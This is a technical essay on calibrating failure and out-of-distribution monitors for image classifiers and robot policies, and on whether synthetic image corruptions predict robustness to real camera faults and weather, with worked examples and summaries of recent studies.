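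Full-spectrum out-of-distribution detection, a 2022 version of the task, adds blurred, noisy and restyled pictures to the familiar inputs. The detector should accept a blurred dog, because it is still a dog, but reject a sharp picture of an animal that the model never learned. The added pictures make the task harder. Suppose ordinary familiar pictures score 0 on average and unfamiliar objects score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC for telling the two groups apart is then 0.92. If blur raises the scores of familiar pictures by 1, the AUC for those pictures is only 0.76, and a test set with equal numbers of sharp and blurred familiar pictures gives 0.84. Real detectors also performed worse when the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, added corrupted and restyled photographs to the familiar inputs in its ImageNet test.

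Full-spectrum detection scores an alarm based on what the picture shows, while the two-by-two table scores it based on whether the model's answer was correct. If the model calls the blurred dog a cat, an alarm counts as a mistake under full-spectrum scoring, even though the user would want the alarm. For a product, the correctness of the model's answer is usually the better criterion.

### An adversarial detector under harmless noise

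Yun and colleagues ran the fixed-threshold test on their detector, which tracks how a network's representation of an image changes from layer to layer. The detector combines two checks. One reconstructs the network's earlier layers from its last one, and a large error suggests an attack. The other alters the image slightly and checks whether the network's answer changes more than its inner representations do. The detector should not flag ordinary noise, because that noise isn't designed to fool the model.

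They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images and then added random noise. At noise strengths of 4/255 and 8/255, the alarm rates were 4.77% and 4.46%, slightly below the target. At 32/255, the rate was 17.51%. With the threshold set for 1%, the rate at 32/255 was 12.38%, about twelve times the target, so the stricter setting again had the larger relative increase.

These figures cover only images for which the noise didn't change the network's prediction. This excludes most cases in which noise caused an error and an alarm would have been useful. But the remaining images are probably easier and lower-scoring than average, so the total alarm rate across all images from a camera with such noise could be higher than 17.51%. The rate also doesn't exactly match the share of correctly classified images that the monitor rejects, because an unchanged prediction can be wrong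 both with and without the noise.

The filter may also explain why the detector rejected only 41.15% of images with weak noise (8/255) at a threshold that rejected half of the clean images. Either the filter removed images with high scores or weak noise lowers the scores. In both cases, the rejection rate of 4.46% at the 5% threshold, though close to the target, doesn't mean that the scores stayed the same.

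In another test, Yun and colleagues compared five alterations at the 5% threshold. The alarm rates were 5.22% for brightness changes, 4.68% for contrast changes, 6.46% for Gaussian blur, 35.00% for Gaussian noise and 78.78% for pixelation. A monitor that works on darker images may thus be unusable on noisy ones, and an average of the five rates would not represent any of them. These rates count alarms on all images, including those that the network misclassified. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so pixelation may have made many of them unreadable, and some of those alarms were probably justified.

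### Robot monitors calibrated on successful runs

Builders of robot monitors have adopted the same calibration method because they can easily record successful runs but can't safely provoke every kind of failure. But a run has many frames, so a 5% alarm rate per frame is far too high. If the frames were independent, a successful run of 100 frames would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. Builders therefore usually calibrate on one number per run, such as the highest score, or build a time-varying threshold that most successful runs never cross. Both methods calibrate on whole runs, which can be exchangeable even though neighbouring frames are not.

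*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor for policies that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead. It compares the overlapping parts of successive plans and adds up the disagreements, on the theory that repeated changes of plan precede failure. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for the physical one. The bound on false alarms applies only to new successful runs from the same distribution. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate by the rank formula, since even setting the threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only a rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

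Agia also tested monitors that measure how similar the robot's observations are to those from the calibration runs. In a task where robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes, these monitors raised false alarms when the policy coped with the new box. They performed well in a task where robots pushed a T-shaped block into place, because unfamiliar blocks usually led to failure. The usefulness of an unfamiliarity score therefore depends on how well the policy generalises, which can change with retraining.

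Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce such false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are highly uncertain. Across five tasks, with one type of threshold, this rule caught 72% of failures and gave false alarms on 16% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either sign appeared caught 98% of failures but gave false alarms on 82% of successful runs.

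The targets in that experiment ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, so 16% is well above them. There are at least two possible reasons. The test included successful runs with changed objects and positions, but the guarantee covers only runs under familiar conditions. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the unfamiliarity score on the same runs, although they note that the proof requires separate sets. They also point out that their guarantee applies to recognizing successes and that a similar one for failures would need failure data.

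Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their monitor predicts the next camera images and uses its uncertainty about them as the score. They set the threshold on seven successful runs, checked it on seven more, and repeated this for 32 different splits of the runs. They aimed to accept 85% of successful runs, and the monitor accepted 87.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points.

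They attribute the mismatch between target and result to the small number of runs, and a calculation supports this. If the threshold is the highest of seven scores and all 14 runs are exchangeable, the average acceptance rate is 87.5% and chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The wide spread is therefore not evidence of a distribution shift, but the test was also too small to reveal a moderate one.

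Ward and colleagues warn that wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings would break the guarantee in long-term use, and that harmless changes such as a new background colour may set off alarms. Their own simulated test shows how hard such alarms are to classify. They recoloured a blue block orange or green and counted these runs as anomalies the monitor should catch. That is right if the policy depends on the block's colour, but otherwise the alarms would be false.

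False alarms from lighting and background are a reason to avoid raw images. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) converts the video into the positions of labelled objects, then checks whether the objects move relative to each other as they did in successful demonstrations. A change in lighting affects this score only if the object tracker makes a mistake, so testers who add noise to the camera images should run the tracker as well as the monitor. Rolland and colleagues call their false alarm level approximate because they use the percentile of the calibration scores without the correction in the rank formula.

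Unfamiliar tasks can weaken monitors as much as unfamiliar images can. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors on simulated tasks from LIBERO by balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs. Guessing scores 50%. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the familiar average, fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones. The paper's own monitor, trained on both failed and successful runs, fell only from 85.2% to 83.4%. Park and colleagues still calibrated the threshold on successful runs alone, with false alarm targets of 15% to 25%, much looser than the 5% in the road-sign example.

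These experiments mostly changed the task, the objects or their positions, so they are weak evidence about degraded cameras. With calibrated thresholds, engineers can easily run a further test by adding noise to the recorded images of successful runs and counting how many runs now cross the threshold. But replaying a recording doesn't show whether the robot would still have succeeded with the noisy images. To separate false alarms from useful warnings, they have to run the policy again with the noise added.

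### Recalibrating on the altered images

If noise causes too many alarms, engineers can repeat the calibration on noisy images. In the worked example, this moves the threshold from 1.645 to 2.645. Yun and colleagues recalibrated their detector separately for each of the five alterations, and the alarm rates all returned to between 4.50% and 5.36%. The rate for pixelated images, for example, fell from 78.78% to 4.88%.

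That success was almost certain because the new calibration images and the new test images came from the same altered distribution. The guarantee would have applied even to a monitor that scored images at random. The result confirms that the calibration procedure works, but it isn't evidence that the monitor tolerates pixelation. The monitor's usefulness after recalibration depends on how many errors it still catches. The table continues the road-sign example.

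| | Nominal images, threshold 1.645 | Noisy images, threshold 1.645 | Noisy images, threshold 2.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 93.2% | 68.2% | 89.7% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 63% | 91% | 63% |
| Error among accepted inputs | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

Recalibration brings the false alarm rate back to 5% and restores most of the readings. It also triples the error among accepted inputs, because the classifier makes three times as many errors on noisy images and the monitor again catches only 63% of those errors. A company that checked only the false alarm rate would miss this increase.

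A test with the fixed threshold estimates how the system will behave as sold when a camera becomes noisy and nobody has noticed. A test with a recalibrated threshold estimates how the system could behave if engineers knew about the noise, had noisy images with correct labels, and installed the new threshold in the affected cameras. The second result is useful for planning maintenance, or for a camera with a known noisy mode that switches thresholds automatically, but it can't replace the first as evidence about unexpected faults.

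A new threshold may also suit only the alteration that produced it. Yun and colleagues showed this with a related score that compares each altered image with its original. They averaged their results over 12 combinations of dataset and network. When they calibrated the threshold on noisy images alone, the false alarm rate was 5.01% for noisy images but 65.60% for cropped images and 54.25% for mirrored ones. When they calibrated it on all three alterations together, each rate was between 4% and 6%. However, this pooled threshold detected fewer attacks, 88.41% compared with 96.12% for a threshold calibrated on crops alone.

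### Thresholds that allow for a shift

Engineers who can't collect images from the new condition can instead use robust conformal prediction to build in a safety margin. The method assumes that the deployment distribution lies within a fixed distance ε of the nominal one and sets a threshold that works for every distribution within that distance.

The calculation is simple if ε bounds the total variation distance, because the probability of any event, including an alarm, can then rise by at most ε. To keep false alarms at or below α after the shift, the engineers calibrate for a nominal rate of α − ε:

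k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉

With 99 scores, α = 5% and ε = 2%, the threshold is the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. In the road-sign example with plenty of data, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 1.88, and the share of errors caught on nominal images falls from about 64% to 55%.

The margin is practical only for small shifts. If ε is 5% or more, no finite threshold can guarantee at most 5% false alarms, and the monitor would have to accept every image. Raising every score in the example by 1 creates a total variation distance of about 38%, far above this limit. A threshold of 2.645 would correct for that particular shift, but robust calibration must keep the guarantee under every shift of the same size, including the one that turns the most accepted images into alarms.

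The value of ε is also hard to know. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies robust conformal prediction to systems such as drone swarms, for which engineers have many simulated flights but few real ones. Its monitor predicts whether the swarm will meet its specification, with a guarantee that holds for any real distribution within ε of the simulated one. The paper acknowledges that ε is often not known exactly and treats it as a setting for how cautious the monitor should be. Its general definition of distance also requires that anything impossible in the design data be impossible in deployment. A camera that loses its red channel breaks that condition if no design image has a blank red channel.

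Testers can use altered images to help choose ε. They can measure how far each alteration shifts the monitor's scores and pick a value that covers the conditions they expect. The guarantee then depends on the real fault shifting the scores no further than the simulated one did.

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the fixed threshold and corrects it during use. In a simple version, the monitor changes the threshold after each image that the model has read correctly:

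new τ = old τ + γ(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the monitor rejected the image and 0 if it accepted it, and γ sets the size of the correction. With γ = 0.05 and α = 5%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0475 and each correct acceptance lowers it by 0.0025. The two movements balance when one image in 20 causes a false alarm. Adding up the corrections over T images gives

average false alarm rate − α = (last τ − first τ) / (γT)

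If the threshold moves by no more than 5 in total, the average after 10,000 images is within one percentage point of the target. This holds without assuming exchangeability, even if the noise keeps changing.

The method requires feedback on whether the model was right. A van might get this a second later from a closer view of the sign, but many systems never do. If engineers instead based the corrections on all images, without checking the answers, the monitor would accept 95% of images in any conditions, even in fog so dense that the classifier misread half the signs.

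The correction also takes time. If noise suddenly raises every score by 1, the threshold in the example at first rises by only about 0.01 per image and takes several hundred images to settle. A burst of 20 noisy frames from a loose connector would end before the monitor had adjusted much. A test of an adaptive monitor therefore has to present images in a realistic order, for example 1,000 clean ones followed by 1,000 noisy ones, and report the false alarm rate for each stretch. Shuffling the images would give the monitor a constant mixture and hide the period when it performs worst.

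## Do results on augmented images predict results on real ones?

Companies test models and monitors on altered images in the hope that the results carry over to real ones. Two large comparisons came to opposite conclusions about whether they do. One from 2020 found that robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted robustness to natural ones, while one from 2025 concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real bad weather. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured robustness and which real images they used.

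### Robustness beyond nominal accuracy

A better classifier usually scores higher on every test set, including the hard ones. If one model beats another on foggy photographs, it may be especially good with fog, or it may just be the better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a quantity they call effective robustness:

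ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on nominal images and acc₂(f) is its accuracy under the shift. The function β gives the accuracy under the shift expected of an ordinary model with the same nominal accuracy. A model with ρ = 0 does as well under the shift as expected, and a model with ρ = 5 points does five points better.

They estimated β from 78 ordinary networks, which had learned from ImageNet's standard training set without special measures for robustness. They plotted each network's accuracy under the shift against its nominal accuracy and fitted a straight line:

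logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b

The logit of an accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy can be a large change in the number of errors. The line fitted almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that three members of the team had helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Nominal accuracy explained nearly all the differences between the ordinary networks on ImageNetV2.

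A model can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on the shifted images. In a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without such training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is model f after a change meant to make it more robust. A useful change has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

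"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including 38 types of corruption, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. Several models had high effective robustness to corruptions, meaning they did much better on corrupted images than their nominal accuracy predicted, but most of these did not do better than predicted on ImageNetV2. When ordinary networks were excluded, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Results for the other natural shifts were similar. This is strong evidence against treating a good average over many corruptions as proof of general robustness.

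The ImageNetV2 result is weaker evidence against a test that simulates a worn camera. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so resistance to noise or fog can do little to raise a network's score. The models also differed very little on ImageNetV2 after accounting for nominal accuracy, and the clearest outliers among the accurate models were only one or two points above the fitted line. With 10,000 test photographs, a score of 70% has a standard error of almost half a point, which weakens any correlation involving such small differences.

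Taori and colleagues acknowledge that particular corruptions may predict particular natural shifts. In their data, brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more closely with differences between datasets than other corruptions did. But networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the correlation doesn't show that resistance to blur caused the better results.

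The figure of 0.24 may also not apply to today's large vision models, which are routinely trained on far more data than ImageNet's standard training set. Only 30 of the tested models had been trained that way, and they were the main exception to the general result that nothing helped.

### Synthetic corruptions and real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, chose real images that match the corruptions more closely. They tested semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in typical weather. The real test images came from ACDC, which shows similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes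 photographs at severity 3.

Each model's score is its mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The score is the average over all classes. The table gives the correlation between the models' synthetic and real scores.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
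|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models that did well on corrupted photographs also tended to do well in real bad weather. Each model's worst score among the 15 corruptions predicted its real score slightly better than its average did. Two other accuracy measures gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. Synthetic snow ranked the models much as real snow did, although the two look different to a person, so a developer could use it to help choose a model for winter streets.

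A corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. Results on synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice on the photograph, tracked results on real fog more closely than results on synthetic fog did. Results on the standard brightness corruption had a low correlation with results on real night images, which is unsurprising because the corruption lightens a picture, whereas night darkens it and adds glare.

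The individual correlations are also imprecise. Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of architecture and image encoder for Cityscapes. If each were an independent data point, the 95% interval would be about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The true uncertainty is larger because six of the combinations are different sizes of one design. Synthetic snow does seem to be a better substitute than synthetic fog, but frost may have had a higher correlation than fog only by chance.

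ACDC has no images with a dropped colour channel or with sensor noise as the only fault. Its night images are probably noisier than its daytime ones, but they are also dark and full of artificial light. The correlation of 0.759 is therefore not evidence that adding Gaussian noise or blanking the red channel predicts the effect of a real sensor fault.

### Why the two answers differ

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues first subtracted the score predicted from each model's nominal accuracy. Five hypothetical models show how much this subtraction can matter. Model E was trained on noisy images, and the other four had ordinary training.

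| Model | Nominal | Synthetic shift | Natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| D | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| E (trained on noise) | 80% | 72% | 65% |

For models A to D, each synthetic score is the nominal score minus 20 points, and each natural score is the nominal score minus 15. The synthetic and natural scores therefore correlate perfectly, but the synthetic scores predict the natural ones no better than the nominal scores do.

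Model C, an ordinary model with the same nominal accuracy as E, scores 60% on the synthetic shift and 65% on the natural one. Model E's effective robustness is therefore 12 points on synthetic images and zero on natural ones. The raw correlation across all five models is still 0.92, but a company that chose the model with the best synthetic score would pick E over D and get 65% on natural images instead of 75%.

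Testers can estimate how much of a raw correlation comes from general accuracy. Write S for the synthetic score, N for the natural score and A for the nominal score. The partial correlation, which describes how S and N vary together once the effect of A has been removed, is

r(S, N given A) = [r(S,N) − r(S,A) × r(N,A)] / √[(1 − r(S,A)²) × (1 − r(N,A)²)]

In the segmentation study, the correlation between synthetic and natural scores, r(S,N), is 0.759. If both scores correlated with the nominal score at 0.85, their partial correlation controlling for the nominal score would be only 0.13. If both correlated with it at 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.62. So an r(S,N) of 0.759 doesn't establish whether the synthetic test adds almost nothing or a lot to what the nominal score already predicts.

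General accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole result. Mild brightening does little harm to most networks, so scores on brightened photographs should be close to the nominal scores. The brightened scores correlated with the night scores at only 0.270. If nominal accuracy predicts performance in snow equally poorly, the synthetic snow test provided information that nominal accuracy didn't.

The choice of real images matters too. It is easy to see why resistance to synthetic snow would help in real snow, but not why it would help on the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2. The two findings are compatible if results on synthetic corruptions predict results on real images well only when the real condition damages images in a similar way.

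Neither study shows whether a model that passes a synthetic test will score high enough on natural images, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If every natural score in the table were 20 points lower, the synthetic and natural scores of models A to D would still correlate perfectly. But model D, which scored 70% on the synthetic test, would score only 55% on natural images.

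### From segmentation to stereo vision

In *DISPBENCH*, Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) used the segmentation result to justify synthetic tests for disparity estimation. This task estimates how far away each point is by measuring how much it shifts between pictures from two side-by-side cameras. They knew of no labelled stereo pictures of real bad weather, so they tested the models on synthetic corruptions and cited the segmentation study as proof that these can stand in for real conditions. In an appendix, they called the same step "a safe assumption" for optical flow, which measures how pixels move between video frames.

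The tasks differ in ways that could make this assumption wrong. A segmentation model has to recognise a car, while a stereo model has to find the same point in two pictures. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a real snowflake appears in both pictures with a shift that fits its distance, but the standard corruptions ignore distance. If the software draws separate flakes for each picture, the flakes in one have no match in the other, which could disturb a stereo model much more than real snow would.

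The stereo study's most worrying finding was that two newer transformer models performed worse in simulated snow, frost and fog than two older networks. For fog, however, even the segmentation study found only a weak link between synthetic and real scores. Testing the stereo models on a small set of image pairs taken in real fog, with distances measured by a laser scanner, would give better evidence than an analogy with segmentation.

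*DISPBENCH* also argues against using simulators. Agnihotri and colleagues found no correlation between results on corrupted images from FlyingThings3D, an animated dataset of objects flying through space, and results on corrupted street photographs from KITTI. They took the corrupted photographs to represent real conditions, concluded that the corrupted animations don't, and ruled out driving simulators such as CARLA for this purpose.

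The KITTI results cover only two architectures, and FlyingThings3D looks nothing like a simulated street. The reasoning would be unsound even with more models, because two correlations don't determine the third. If results on corrupted photographs have a correlation of 0.759 with results in real conditions and 0 with results on corrupted animations, the correlation between the last two could still be anything from −0.65 to 0.65.

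### Which corruptions predict best

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked how testers should choose corruptions to predict robustness to natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on either one makes it more robust to the other. One category is a mixture, and the others roughly correspond to spatial distortion, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortion.

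Across 21 networks, the accuracy losses from two corruptions in the same category correlated at 0.67 on average, but those from two corruptions in different categories correlated at only 0.10. A network that stays accurate under noise may therefore lose a lot of accuracy under a colour fault. Testing with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise is little better for predicting accuracy under colour faults than testing with one of them.

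Next, they drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs and compared the losses with those on five natural test sets.

| Categories covered | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

For a given number of corruptions, covering more categories raised the correlation. ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions, reached 0.702, slightly less than the average for six corruptions from six categories. Balance between categories also mattered, since the correlation for 12 corruptions from all six fell from 0.740 to as little as 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues let some categories dominate.

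These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, partly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. More accurate networks tend to lose fewer points on both corrupted images and natural shifts, so the two drops can correlate even if no network is more robust than its accuracy predicts. The networks that Laugros and colleagues compared range from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 with extra training on web images, and these two differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, although the paper states that the networks have similar nominal accuracy.

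The differences in the table are also small for a sample of 21 networks, where a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1. ImageNetV2 is an exception to part of the pattern, because ImageNet-C and a related older benchmark predicted the losses there better than the new designs did, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 against at most 0.794. The results support adding different kinds of corruption before more versions of the same kind, at least when the shift is not known in advance.

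### Augmented training and real shifts

Training experiments provide indirect evidence. If training on altered images also helps a network under a real shift, the alteration and the shift probably have something in common. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) used four new collections of real images to test whether such training helps with natural shifts, and disputed the claim that it doesn't.

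ImageNet-R is a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 63.9% of them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network with AugMix, which combines simple image operations at random, and DeepAugment, which passes each picture through an image-processing network whose workings they had deliberately disturbed. Together, these augmentations cut the error to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary pictures of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% before and 8.0% after). Training with speckle noise alone cut the ImageNet-R error only to 62.1%.

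Nominal accuracy can't explain that improvement. Taori and colleagues found the same effect when they added ImageNet-R to their analysis, where the combined method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The two groups disagree mainly about how widely this result generalizes.

Another collection, closer to camera testing, consists of 1,000 blurry photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues gathered from the web. They found that robustness to synthetic blur did correlate with robustness to real blur. Synthetic blur resembles real blur, as synthetic snow resembles real snow in the segmentation study.

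Augmentation did little for other shifts. Networks trained to classify North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the same region and 56.7% of pictures from France. None of the augmentation methods helped much, probably because French shops look different in ways that altering pixels doesn't imitate. Pictures from an older camera raised the error only to 28.6%, which left little room for improvement. On clothing photographs in which the size, viewpoint and visibility of the clothes changed, every method performed close to the baseline.

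### Real photographs with varied camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues displayed 2,000 labelled photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different sensor amplification, shutter speeds and apertures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images with real noise and exposure errors, all processed by the camera's software.

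The researchers trained six versions of ResNet-50 and tested each on the original photographs, ImageNet-C and the captured images. The table shows each version's accuracy in per cent.

| Alterations in training | Captured images in training | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | no | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same plus colour changes | no | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
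| The same plus AugMix and DeepAugment | no | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping and flipping | yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| The same plus colour changes | yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| The same plus AugMix and DeepAugment | yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it by 1.3 points on the captured images. The small loss could be chance, since the captured test images show only 1,000 different originals, but the gain on synthetic corruptions clearly didn't carry over to the captured images, much as with the invented model E. Training on captured images raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 4 to 6 points.

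Across these six versions, the scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES correlate at about −0.15. Six networks are too few for a firm estimate, and three of them had the advantage of training on captured images. Still, their nominal scores are almost equal, so general accuracy can't produce a correlation.

Baek and colleagues also tested eleven existing models, and those that were more accurate on the original images were usually more accurate on images taken with manual camera settings. Accuracy ranged from 86.3% to 94.7% on the originals and from 50.2% to 79.6% with manual settings, and the correlation between the two was about 0.91. A synthetic test could probably have ranked these models well too, but accuracy on the originals already did.

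One of the eleven comparisons favours augmentation. A ResNet-50 with AugMix, DeepAugment and a larger training set scored 61.4% on the images with manual settings, against 50.2% for the plain version, although their nominal scores differed by less than a percentage point. The comparison can't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the extra data.

Camera settings had a larger effect than most differences between models. The plain ResNet-50 classified 32.2% of the images correctly with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual settings. Baek and colleagues picked those settings after seeing the results, so 80.1% is an upper limit. Altering a stored photograph leaves the choice of exposure out of the test, as in the earlier example of the oncoming headlights.

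The captured images also showed that a monitor that detects unknown objects well may still miss the errors caused by a badly exposed image. ViM, a recent detector of unfamiliar inputs, was better than older methods at recognising objects from unknown classes, but it was among the worst on the captured images. At settings where the classifier got almost everything wrong, ViM accepted many of the images as familiar. An older method, which uses only the probability of the classifier's top answer, separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

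Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph of a screen is an imperfect substitute for a photograph of an object. A screen is flat and gives off its own light, so the lamps can't cast shadows within the scene. *SenseShift6D* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) instead used six household objects, each placed on a turntable in a dark room, and varied the lighting, the colour camera's exposure and gain, and the depth sensor's mode. The models had to estimate the object's position and orientation, together called its 6D pose.

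Han and colleagues trained three models in three ways, all of which included computer-generated images. The first also used photographs taken with default settings, the second added digital changes such as contrast and brightness, and the third used photographs with real variation in lighting and camera settings. The table shows the percentage of poses under varied lighting with an average error below 5% of the object's diameter.

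| Model | Camera exposure in the test | Default photographs | Digital changes | Real variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraPose | automatic | 83.8 | 79.2 | 84.9 |
| ZebraPose | random manual settings | 41.3 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| GDRNPP | automatic | 81.3 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| GDRNPP | random manual settings | 42.1 | 57.0 | 78.4 |
| HiPose | automatic | 89.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| HiPose | random manual settings | 52.9 | 83.2 | 94.1 |

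With random settings, digital changes helped all three models, achieving between 41% and 74% of the gain from real variation, so the two kinds of variation evidently have something in common. With automatic exposure, digital changes helped two models but made ZebraPose 4.6 points worse. Real variation may have helped more partly because its training set was about 3.5 times as large as the default one. The test used the same camera and six objects as the training, though with different settings and poses.

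Han and colleagues compared ways to train a model, so their results don't directly measure how well a score on altered images predicts a score on real ones. ImageNet-ES would allow a direct check, because its original images are available. Testers could measure the camera's noise, digitally imitate each of the 54 combinations of lighting and manual settings in the test set, and compare a model's score on the imitations with its score on the captured images. The difference for each combination would estimate A(Q) − A(T(P)), the part of the error that doesn't shrink with more altered images.

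## What a passed test does and does not establish

Suppose the road-sign company imitates its ageing camera as closely as it can, fixes the pass mark in advance, and the classifier passes. The company would like to conclude that the classifier is robust in deployment. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The correct answer survives the alteration.
2. The alteration is new to the model.
3. The tested conditions include the ones that matter.
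4. The score weights the conditions as they will occur in use.
5. Accuracy on single images carries over to the behaviour of the whole system.

### Does the correct answer survive?

Suppose a classifier uses a camera in the driver's cab to read a railway signal with a single lamp that shines either red or green. To imitate a failed colour filter, the testers convert the photographs to grey with the standard formula. A red lamp with RGB values (0.90, 0.10, 0.10) and a green lamp with RGB values (0.10, 0.50, 0.15) both get a grey value of 0.34, so nobody could tell them apart from the lamp alone.

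If 900 of 1,000 test signals are green, a classifier that labels every lamp green when the images are in greyscale scores 90%. It would pass a test with a 90% threshold but misread all 100 red signals. If half the signals are red, the same classifier scores 50%, and the low score mostly reflects the colour information lost in the conversion to greyscale. Blanking the red channel causes a different problem: it leaves the green lamp green but turns the red one almost black, so the red lamp looks switched off.

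Railway rules generally tell drivers to treat an unlit signal as a stop signal, so the testers can change the expected answer for images in which the lamp is unreadable. The system should then pass the test only if it rejects the image or stops the train.

Testers can also check beforehand that people can still read the altered images. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric Parrots* for a test of spatial reasoning that uses drawn scenes such as gear trains and stacks of blocks. A program computes each answer from the coordinates it uses to draw the scene, so the original labels contain no human errors. The researchers added Gaussian noise to 680 images, with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40 on the 0–255 scale, using the same noise in all three colour channels so that no model would mistake coloured specks for part of the drawing.

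Before querying any model, the researchers compared clean and noisy versions of a scene from each of the 34 task types to judge whether a person could still find the information the questions asked for. They planned to exclude any condition that failed, but all 136 combinations of task type and noise level passed, including the 34 clean ones. At the strongest noise level, Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1 points of accuracy, the most of the ten models tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1.

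The check makes unreadable pictures an unlikely explanation for the 6.1 points, but each comparison showed only one scene, while the test used about 20 per task type. A crowded drawing may become unreadable sooner than a simple one. Using the same noise in every channel also made the test a less accurate simulation of most colour cameras.

A small drop in score doesn't always mean that a model is robust. The model Inkling fell 4.3 points under the strongest noise, from 38.7% to 34.4%. Always giving the most common answer scored 34.2% on a larger set of the same kinds of question, so Inkling may have lost nearly everything it had gained by looking at the pictures.

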